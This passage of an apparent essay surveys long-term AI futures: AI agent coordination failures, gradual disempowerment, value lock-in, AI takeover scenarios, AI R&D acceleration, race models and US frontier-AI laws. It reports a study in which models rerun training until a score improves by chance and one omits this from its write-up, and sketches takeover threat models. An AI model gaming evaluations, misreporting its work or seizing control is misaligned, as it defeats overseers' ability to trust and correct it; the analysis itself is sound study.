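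Groups can also fail because their members think alike. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. When they added a sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty, and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people noticed the emptier road and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a simple fix for a similar problem. Giving each of nine agents a different number raised the jobs completed from about 5 or 6 out of 8 to more than 7 for two models, but did not help a third.

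These experiments support one premise of the argument, that making each AI behave well doesn't guarantee good behaviour from the group, but they are much weaker evidence about a civilisation. None measured people losing control, and no team went out of business for being careful, although that pressure drives the whole process. Members of human committees also leave responsibilities to one another, and societies have survived it. The remedies don't automatically scale up either. An experimenter can appoint a safety lead with one line of instructions, but no one has that authority over the world economy. Regulators do a similar job within a country, and the clinic results suggest that good rules can make a large difference where someone can set them.

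### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such stories treat people as onlookers. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down. New technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than weavers did. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so a single worldwide loss of control is unlikely. He thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity",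 before the technology arrives.

Jedlička is right that a smooth, unopposed decline is improbable. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance mostly to explain why it would fail. Still, the machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička himself describes their direct impact as often short-lived. Differences between countries could make matters worse if the ones that hand over most to AI become the strongest. Conflict makes the future harder to predict but no safer, since a government that fears unrest has another reason to automate its police. Resistance would have the best chance early on, while employers and armies still need people.

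Another objection is that AI advisers on people's side would warn them. They might, but a warning doesn't remove the incentive. Suppose each of 100 firms gains 5 by handing its decisions to AI, and every firm loses 0.1 from each handover because people lose a little control over the economy. An honest adviser would tell its owner that handing over brings the firm a net gain of 4.9, but that if all the firms do it, each will be 5 worse off. The owner could believe both statements and still go ahead.

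Besides warning people, honest advisers could draft an agreement between the 100 firms, check that everyone was keeping to it and suggest penalties for cheating. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list AI delegates among the possible remedies. If alignment goes well, gradual disempowerment should be considerably easier to stop than they suggest. But people would need a way to tell whether their advisers were honest. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes a world in which very few humans understand the most important domains. People in that world would struggle to check the advice.

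People would also keep their legal powers, at least at first. Voters could still elect governments and shareholders could still dismiss boards. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge's point that England's landed aristocrats owned most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The precedent is partly comforting, because the decline took generations, the House of Lords kept its veto until 1911, and many of the families stayed rich. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, who needed food and clean air as much as they did, and AI systems would not share those needs. Legal rights are most useful for changing course while some people still know how to run things another way.

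### What would interrupt the process

Machines might remain unable to do some necessary work, and the people who did it could still bargain. Otherwise, people would have to deliberately keep themselves necessary. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human decisions in critical matters, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. They expect such rules to be stopgaps, because the more a rule reduces output, the more anyone can gain by evading it.

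Much depends on whether a rule covers every competitor. If the law made all supermarket chains check their orders, no chain could undercut the others by skipping the checks, and customers would pay about 2 per cent more. A country could probably enforce that among its own shops. Enforcing such a rule on exporters or armies would be much harder because their rivals are abroad, so it would need international agreement.

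O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that AI built in an economy devoted to endless growth is unlikely to serve human wellbeing. They propose that the economy aim for enough instead of the maximum, with caps on resource use. This resembles the case for limited optimisation in a single AI, and it has the same weakness, because whoever keeps maximising gets ahead. A cap on energy or computing would at least be easier to verify than a change in goals.

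People would also need to notice the process in time. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends unsupervised and how complicated laws are becoming. A more direct test would be for a ministry or a bank to run for a week without AI, as hospitals rehearse for power cuts. An institution that couldn't do this would have little practical use for its legal right to switch the AI off.

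Bostrom's own answer to runaway competition was a singleton, his term for a single authority at the top of the world order strong enough to control how minds multiply and compete. A singleton could be a democratic world government or a dictatorship, and it would have no rivals to expose its mistakes.

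## Can a future be abundant and still fail, and would it last?

A future could be an existential catastrophe even if people kept control of their machines and shared what the machines produced, so that everyone had enough and nobody had to work. A comfortable civilisation might permanently lose most of its potential without noticing.

Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill argue in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that an abundant future is likely to fail unless people deliberately aim for something better. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and hardly any animal or digital being suffers. It is hard to see what this future lacks, perhaps even for the people living in it.

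### How a utopia could lose most of its value

The digital minds in this utopia may not suffer, but if people own them like software, their lives could be far worse than they might have been. On some moral views, owning such a being is wrong even if it enjoys its work, and deleting it kills it. Giving digital minds full rights is also risky, because they could soon outvote humans, and anyone who thinks human values are especially important might count that as the loss of nearly everything.

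Population size matters too. Maximising total welfare favours 100 billion people with a welfare of 20 each over 10 billion with 80 each. But some philosophers count only the part of each person's welfare above a critical level, and subtract any shortfall below it. With a critical level of 30, the larger population is worth minus 1,000 billion and the smaller one plus 500 billion.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a good life consists of pleasant experience alone, getting what one wants, or a list of goods that includes knowledge and friendship. Today the disagreement hardly affects policy, because health and education help on all three accounts. A civilisation that could design minds would have to choose between them. It might fill planets with minds that feel constant bliss but know nothing and love nobody. Someone who cares only about experience could call this the best possible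 use of a planet, while someone who values friendship would see almost no value in it.

Nearly all the resources people could ever use are in space. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that a civilisation from Earth could affect 20 billion galaxies. If value grows in proportion to resources, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. There is no obviously fair way to divide the other galaxies. First come, first served would favour whoever was most willing to grab them, and equal shares would give many galaxies to people who would waste them. Some environmentalists would want to leave most of space alone.

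### Multiplying the factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be the product of several factors, so one very low factor makes the whole value low. Suppose there are five factors, each scored between 0 and 1. A future that scores 0.7 on all of them is worth 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. A future that scores 1 on four and 0.1 on the fifth has a higher average, 0.82, but is worth only 0.1. Similarly, severe depression can spoil a life in which everything else is going well.

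If the five scores are independent and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the average future is worth 1/32, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth only slightly more.

The model illustrates fragility but can't measure it. Nobody knows how many factors there are, and a longer list makes the future look worse, since ten scores of 0.7 multiply to less than 0.03. The scores are also unlikely to be independent. A society that thought carefully about digital minds would probably think carefully about space as well. If all five scores always matched, the average future would be worth 1/6 instead of 1/32, even though the average score on each factor stayed the same.

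### Survival and flourishing

In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill compares this kind of loss with the risk of catastrophe. He treats the expected value of the future as

value = S × F

where S is the probability of avoiding a future worth almost nothing, and F is the average value of the futures that avoid it. Extinction counts as 0 and the best feasible future as 1. If S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, the future is worth 0.08. Making survival certain would raise this to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large.

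The ratio depends heavily on S and F. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives 1.9 if S is 0.65 and F is 0.5, and 9,801 if S is 0.99 and F is 0.01. Flourishing offers the larger gain whenever S is greater than F. If F is 0.1, this holds as long as the risk of catastrophe is below 90 per cent, as MacAskill notes in a comment on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*.

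The comparison is between completely solving one problem and completely solving the other, so it leaves out how hard each would be to solve. MacAskill considers this the weakest point in his case. A single company or foundation can pay for alignment research, but rules for digital minds or distant galaxies would need agreement between governments.

The unit of value is more contentious. A future is worth 0.1 if having it for certain is as good as a 10 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. "Best feasible" means better than 99.99 per cent of the ways things could go. Anyone who values common-sense utopia at 0.1 should therefore trade it for an 11 per cent chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise. Most people would surely refuse. If they would also refuse a 50 per cent chance, by this definition they value common-sense utopia at more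 than 0.5.

*The Basic Case for Better Futures* counts a future as almost worthless if it achieves less than a thousandth of the value of the best one. If value grows in proportion to resources, a common-sense utopia of a hundred billion happy people confined to the solar system would fall far below that threshold and count as an existential catastrophe.

Forethought adds that a world which needs saving may not be heading for a good future anyway. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and a future worth 0.19, or badly run, with a 38 per cent risk and a future worth 0.01. If somebody prevents a catastrophe, the odds are 19 to 1 that the world was badly run, so the future they saved is worth only 0.019 on average. This assumes that a badly run world stays badly run, but a narrow escape might persuade people to change.

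### Is common-sense utopia good enough?

A liberal could reply that the future is going well if people can live the lives they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "easygoing" if many different futures satisfy it and "fussy" if few do. They argue that most plausible views are fussy once stated precisely.

The natural defence of an easygoing view is that value has an upper limit, so extra galaxies eventually add almost nothing. This defence doesn't work if the limit applies to the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations. Humanity's contribution would then be too small to bring the total noticeably closer to the limit, so each extra galaxy that humanity used well would add about as much as the one before.

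The limit could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. In that case it matters how good and bad things combine. Suppose that good things can add at most 1 and bad things can subtract at most 1, and that one star system full of either reaches half its limit. A civilisation that filled all 10²² stars within reach with happy lives, except for one system of misery, would be worth at most 0.5. Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit avoids this result but produces another strange one. If a million galaxies of misery cancelled out the same amount of joy, adding one happy solar system would turn a worthless future into a mostly great one.

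The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed multiplying average welfare by a function of population that levels off as population grows. Adding one solar system to those million galaxies would then make almost no difference. But the value of creating a happy person would depend on how well off unrelated people were on the other side of the universe.

The alternative is no easier to accept. If value grows in proportion to resources, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill also show that the verdict on such a utopia depends heavily on how people handle their moral doubts. Someone might give equal weight to three views, two of which value common-sense utopia at 0.8 and one at 0.0001. The average is 0.53, so the utopia would count as mostly great. But this averaging assumes that the difference in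 value between extinction and the best future is equally large on all three views. If it is far larger on the third, that view dominates the average, which then falls sharply. The essay gives good reasons not to assume that abundance and freedom are enough, but it does not establish a low number such as 0.1.

A low score doesn't mean life would be bad. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026), from the Effective Altruism Forum, Moorhouse points out that a future worth one hundred-thousandth of the best could still be far better than today, and its joys would be real.

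In the same thread, a commenter named Rafael questions whether to aim for the best future at all. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a near-best future to finding a small island. Rafael pictures society as a ship already drifting through better and worse waters, and thinks the crew should head for better waters nearby because they will probably miss the island. Moorhouse answers that aiming for great futures is only a rule of thumb, and hopes that both approaches mostly lead to the same actions, such as preventing a few people from gaining too much power. But Rafael cites the philosopher Gerald Gaus's warning that the nearest improvement can lie in the opposite direction from the best outcome. For example, a ban on digital minds might soon prevent a great deal of cruelty but rule out most of the good lives there could ever be.

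Rafael's approach has a practical advantage, because people can often tell whether life is getting better but can't tell whether they are approaching a future nobody can describe. The approach would work badly for losses that leave nobody dissatisfied.

### How people might still find the island

People may be able to hit a small target if they aim for it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers tried to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) considers whether people might aim for the best future in the same way.

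They doubt that most people would come to agree on what a good future is. People now agree about health and wealth largely because these help with almost any goal, and that agreement could break down once everybody has both. AI advisers could correct errors of fact and logic, but people might choose advisers who shared their outlook, as politicians do. Objective moral truths, if they exist, may strike people as too alien to act on. Without such truths, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones. Wealth also doesn't reliably make people generous. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6 per cent of what their fortunes would earn at a 5 per cent return.

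Trade offers more hope. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a small minority wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Two groups that each wanted every galaxy would have much less to offer each other. Trade also does little good if a few people hold all the power, because there may then be nobody to bargain for the best moral views.

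Threats are another danger. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless people who do care hand over resources. If suffering matters more than happiness, the harm from carrying out even a few such threats could outweigh a great deal of good.

MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. *Convergence and Compromise* explains that some of these arguments moved him closer to 10 per cent, and that he later settled on 5 to 10. The 0.1 in his calculation is therefore a considered judgement rather than a measurement.

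### Plenty without self-government

Some futures would combine post-scarcity with an AI takeover. The physicist Max Tegmark describes several in *Life 3.0* (2017). In one, a benevolent AI dictator has abolished poverty and disease, and people live comfortably in regions that suit different tastes, but they can't replace the dictator or build a rival. In another, the AI keeps some humans alive for its own reasons, like a zookeeper.

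Keeping humans comfortable would take very little of such an AI's resources. Leaving Earth all the sunlight it absorbs would use about one three-billionth of the Sun's output, which an AI that controlled the solar system could spare even if it cared about people only slightly. An AI that didn't care at all would have no reason to leave even that much, and one that still feared human resistance might kill people before it had enough resources for their share to be trivial.

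People disagree about whether AI rule would be a failure in itself. In the discussion thread, Moorhouse contrasts a "humanity forever" view, on which a great future must keep recognisably human values, with the view that a great future would have to be radically different and might belong to AI successors. The dictator's subjects have lost something essential on the first view, however well they live, while on the second, whether AI rule is a failure depends on how good the AI's values are. An AI that fed humanity but filled the galaxies with something worthless would be a failure on both views.

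A human dictator could also provide plenty. MacAskill points out in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that a ruler who could design the next generation could make citizens who sincerely approved of him, so he wouldn't need secret police. But then nobody would be left to tell him when he was wrong. MacAskill adds that people who gain absolute power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic. Such a ruler might torture his enemies for entertainment while everyone else lived in comfort.

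| Future | Post-scarcity? | AI takeover? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia that never leaves the solar system | Yes | No | Yes, if value grows in proportion to resources |
| Comfortable humans under permanent AI rule | Yes | Yes | Depends on the AI's values and on how much self-government matters |
| Plenty under a permanent human dictator | Yes | No | Probably, unless his values happen to be very good |
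| Human extinction | No | Possibly | Yes |

### How values could last for millions of years

Regimes have fallen because rulers died, heirs disagreed, rivals invaded or new technology upset the balance of power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, could change this. With it, people could preserve complicated values perfectly and build institutions that would pursue them for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

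MacAskill explains how a government that dominated the world might make its constitution last. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, store copies of that AGI in many places, and build every police and military robot to obey the constitution. As the working version changed, the government could reload the original to check that the new one still followed the constitution as intended, much as if the US Supreme Court could ask James Madison what he had meant. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could inspect the other's machines. All of this assumes that someone can reliably give an AI the intended goal.

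Rulers might last as well. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have filled every post in the Politburo, the army and the police with copies of himself. Believers who could edit their minds might make their faith immune to evidence. Once civilisation had discovered every important technology, no new invention would disrupt the order.

A future could become permanent even without a single ruler, because whoever settles a star system first might keep it indefinitely if it is much easier to defend than to attack. The race to settle could also start early. MacAskill estimates that launching small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to the other galaxies within reach, would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output.

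### What could break the lock

A regime with a 1 per cent risk of collapse each year has an even chance of lasting 69 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the risk must be about one in 1.4 million a year.

Keeping copies in distant vaults greatly reduces some risks. If fires and floods destroy one vault in a hundred each year, the chance of losing ten distant vaults in the same year is one in 10²⁰. But every copy would share any mistake in the constitution and any weakness to a computer attack, so shared flaws are a much greater danger to the regime than accidents.

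Rulers could begin with far less than permanent control. A government that was secure for 10 years might use them to secure the next 20, and then the next 40, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls from one period to the next. If the risk stays at 10 per cent, the government has about a 6 per cent chance of surviving the 27 periods it needs to last a billion years. If the risk halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

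A commenter on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* objects that editing minds and designing new ones would make society less stable. That seems right if many people can do it freely, since each edit could change values, but wrong if one authority controls all the editing. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of his case that this could be the most important century in history, and describes his own main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

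Even if lock-in is possible, somebody has to want it. MacAskill thinks somebody will, because rulers have often tried to entrench themselves and their beliefs. But he expects this century to remove only about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, so most of it would remain afterward.

### Is post-scarcity as stable as catastrophe?

Human extinction would be permanent, but another civilisation might later arise on Earth. MacAskill thinks another species would more likely than not build one eventually if most other mammals survived. He also thinks there is around a 50 per cent chance that aliens would settle this part of the cosmos if nothing from Earth did. An AI takeover could be almost as permanent as extinction, because AI systems don't age, can copy themselves exactly and could preserve their goals using the same methods as a dictator.

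A post-scarcity society is easier to lose, but people could rebuild it. Suppose that in each decade there is a 1 per cent chance that a government dismantles it and, once it has gone, a 20 per cent chance that people restore it. Over the long run, it would exist about 95 per cent of the time. That figure holds only while people keep the power and knowledge to restore it. If each century also brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction or takeover, the chance of avoiding both is 37 per cent over 10,000 years and less than 1 per cent over 50,000 years.

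A free and plentiful society can last as long as a catastrophe would only if it keeps making irreversible disasters less likely. If the risk started at 1 per cent a century and halved every century, the total risk over all time would be only about 2 per cent.

Lock-in might be the surest way to bring the risk down that fast. An AGI could enforce a constitution that guaranteed everyone a living and forbade anyone to seize power. But it would also preserve the founders' mistakes, so if they had defined digital minds as property, those minds might remain property for ever.

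In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish and many futures are still open. A society could combine this with a lasting guarantee by fixing only a few things, such as enough to live on and protection against takeover, and leaving the rest to later generations. Guaranteeing everyone enough to live on would hardly constrain those generations, because material needs would take so little of a rich world's output. Protection against takeover would constrain them far more, because an enforcer would have to be stronger than everyone else to stop anyone from ever building a dangerous AI or army. If the enforcer's own goals were wrong, nobody could stop it from taking over.

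## How do the pace of technology and the rules around it change the odds?

Whether people ever need such a powerful enforcer depends partly on how fast AI improves. If it improves slowly, developers can find and fix a dangerous flaw before they build anything stronger. If AI speeds up its own development, several new generations could appear before a parliament finishes debating the first.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

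The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 interviewing researchers and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that the company's models are probably improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true multiple could be nearer 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

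The public evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a combined benchmark score. For Anthropic's models, this score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Including models from every developer lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. METR also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

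*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why researchers must be getting far more than twice as much done if overall progress has doubled in speed. Models improve through more computing power and better methods. If each used to supply half of the progress and only the methods have sped up, they must be improving three times as fast for the total to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If it matters as much as their own work, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much work, because the rate grows with the square root of work when computing power is fixed. After allowing for other assumptions and for easy discoveries running out, Cotra puts the speed-up of researchers at very roughly tenfold, while Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelvefold.

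Other evidence is less dramatic. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports that progress had sped up by April on three of four measures of AI capability, but attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A single invention like this can speed up progress for a while without starting a feedback loop. In its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google said it saw no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it.

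A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, seemed to contradict this. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the quality and pace of the Gemini 4 models. Both statements could be true. Google released four of those models between 13 October and 18 November, so AI's contribution may have grown after the report, or it may have made up for new ideas becoming harder to find. Kavukcuoglu also has a commercial interest in promoting the models.

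AI is already good at choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models eight open-ended research problems and had them design experiments for a fixed coding agent to program. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each problem (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37). The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The models reach good results sooner, but their final scores are still improving at the old rate.

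Inventing a method is harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each to devise a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that neither had seen. Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, apparently by reusing older techniques, and Fable's technique didn't help at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until they got a better score by chance, and Sol didn't mention this in its write-up. Newer models that had probably read the paper still fell short. The study tested only one invention, and the two models are no longer the newest, but it suggests that AI is speeding up human researchers and can't yet replace them.

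Whether the acceleration sustains itself depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If the first doubling of capability took 12 months and each later one took a third less time than the one before, any number of doublings would fit into three years, until chips or electricity ran short. If each took a third longer, the fifth alone would take more than three years. Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

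### What speed does to the odds

Rapid self-improvement makes both post-scarcity and catastrophe more likely this century, and slow ordinary growth less likely. It probably raises the odds of catastrophe more. Abundance would be just as welcome ten years later, but a misspecified goal is more dangerous if the next model arrives before anyone has understood the last one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), imagine the discoveries and events of 1925 to 2025 all happening within ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. They expect AI to produce comparable progress in under a decade. People would still think at their usual speed, and elections and treaties would take about as long as they do now. Some of this danger would disappear if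 AI sped up alignment research as much as everything else. But it is easier to tell whether a model scores higher than whether it has become more trustworthy, so AI may well speed up work on improving scores more than work on trustworthiness.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much slower transition. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. They think adoption can go no faster than people and institutions can change. Factories took around forty years to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. Hospitals are slower still to adopt new tools, since mistakes there can kill people. If AI follows this pattern, people will have decades to find and correct its failures.

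Their argument is strong for hospitals but much weaker for AI companies, which can start using a new model on the day they finish it. A system could therefore become extremely capable in a laboratory while the rest of the economy has barely changed. It could also do harm without having any customers, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face during a test. Slow adoption might delay abundance more than it delays the danger.

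### How many developers?

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build the first transformative AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The enmity e ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

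Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. This pays only if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, the value to the runner-up of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore stay in front by choosing

s = Δ/e

or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader accepts an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity fell to 0.4, the leader would accept 50 per cent.

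The average risk depends on how many teams there are and what they know. These figures follow from the model when μ is 2 and e is 1.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race closer and so more dangerous. Knowing rivals' capabilities also increases the risk, because a team that sees a close rival has a reason to take more risks. Lower enmity between teams reduces the risk in every case. With five fully informed teams, halving enmity reduces it from 67 to 45 per cent. If teams hardly mind losing and each knows only its own capability, adding a third team can make the race slightly safer, because the winner is likely to be more capable and can take more precautions.

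The percentages aren't forecasts, because the model assumes that a single race decides everything, that each team chooses its safety level once, and that safety always slows a team down. In reality, an AI that ignores instructions may also be harder to sell. The result about knowledge covers only what teams know about capabilities, so it isn't an argument against inspections. A team that learns its rival is being careful has less reason to skimp on safety.

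Still, developers are under pressure to race. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, warn that those who race may spend less on safety research, refuse to wait for tests, and avoid controls that make an AI slower. The field is also getting more crowded. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), investors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into one newcomer, Recursive Superintelligence, which wants to build AI that improves itself.

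A developer without rivals could take as long as it liked. Bostrom and colleagues suggest it might even be worth choosing a path that gives one actor a decisive advantage, so that it could stabilise the world if a failure to cooperate threatened human survival. But the same advantage would let it rule everyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the danger of a human takeover to come before the danger of an AI takeover, because it is easier for AI to help people who already have power than to seize power by itself.

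Reducing the number of developers therefore lowers the risk of misaligned AI but raises the risk of permanent dictatorship. A few developers working under shared safety rules would be less dangerous than either a race among many or a monopoly. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping advanced AI available to many parties. Wider access to finished models would limit any one owner's power without adding another developer to the race, but it would also let more people misuse them.

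### Enough for the loser

The size of the prize might make rivals fight harder, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that it also gives them a reason to cooperate. If a well-managed transition would make everyone enormously rich, a smaller share of a safe future could be worth more than a chance at all of a dangerous one.

Racing to develop AI can be a bad bet even for a country that will probably win, because extra wealth matters less to someone who is already rich. For example, two countries might expect AI to bring them 1,000 units of wealth in total, with 500 each if they cooperate, or 900 for the winner and 100 for the loser if they race. A country that is 70 per cent sure of winning can expect 660 units from a race, which is more than it would get by cooperating. But if every doubling of wealth is equally valuable, the winner gains only 0.85 of a doubling compared with cooperating, while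 the loser loses 2.3 doublings. Racing is therefore worse on average for that country, even without counting the risk of catastrophe.

This reasoning won't persuade a leader who wants to be on top, since only one country can rank highest. The countries have to agree before anyone knows who will win, because the winner would have no reason to share afterwards. A credible promise to share would also make losing less terrible, which is what lower enmity means in the race model.

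### Which technologies should come first?

Bostrom has long argued for differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones so that the protection arrives first. For example, a vaccine is more useful if it exists before the disease appears.

Suppose terrorists will be able to build a deadly virus ten years from now, and a defence against it will be ready in twelve. If there is a 2 per cent chance each year that somebody releases the virus before the defence is ready, the total risk over the two-year gap is about 4 per cent. If AI made all research twice as fast, the gap would shrink to one year and the risk to 2 per cent. But AI might halve the time it takes to design the virus without speeding up clinical trials or the construction of factories. The gap would then grow to seven years, and the risk to 13 per cent.

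AI will probably speed up some fields more than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to help most in fields that depend on reasoning or simulation, and less where experiments are slow and expensive. A government could respond by building the parts of a defence that take longest to build in advance, such as vaccine factories and air filters. It could also give defenders first use of new AI systems, for example to repair software before attackers find the flaws.

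The distinction between safety and capability isn't always clear. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to align AI, and it turned awkward text predictors into chatbots that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use. A tool that finds flaws in software helps attackers as well as defenders. Funding protective measures early is still one of the safer policies, since they are useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly and don't require a rival's consent.

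### Can faster growth lower the total risk?

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue that technological acceleration can make humanity safer overall, even if it increases the danger for a while. One reason is that a faster civilisation spends less time at each dangerous stage. If a stage lasts 50 years and carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, the total risk is 39 per cent. Getting through it in 25 years reduces the risk to 22 per cent.

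The other reason is that richer people will pay more for safety, because an extra purchase means less to them and they have more to lose. MacAskill and Moorhouse report a level of risk aversion from US federal guidelines which implies that an extra dollar is worth only 38 per cent as much to someone whose income has doubled. Aschenbrenner and Trammell conclude that under good policy the yearly risk would first rise with technology and then fall. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets's similar curve for inequality. Faster growth means reaching the low-risk end of the curve sooner.

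The argument fails if the danger comes from the speed itself. In the same example, suppose that going twice as fast also doubles the yearly risk, to 2 per cent. The total risk over 25 years is then about 40 per cent, so going faster doesn't reduce it. If it quadruples the yearly risk, the total rises to 64 per cent. The second part of the argument also works only if somebody spends the extra wealth on safety, which is doubtful in a race.

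Nuclear arsenals fit the optimistic version fairly well, because they are dangerous every year they exist. Misaligned AI looks more like an exception, because each new system brings its own risk and developers in a hurry do less to reduce it. Faster progress in medicine or clean energy could therefore make the world safer, while faster progress in AI could make it more dangerous.

### What can today's rules stop?

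Existing American laws mostly require developers to disclose information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It allows only 72 hours for incident reports and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Fines for a first violation reach $1 million, at most 0.2 per cent of such a company's annual revenue. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028.

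These laws can expose a company that breaks its own promises, and they make accidents harder to hide. None of them requires a company to get a licence before training a model or using it to design the next one. A developer could comply with all three by publishing a framework and filing its reports on time, and still build something catastrophic.

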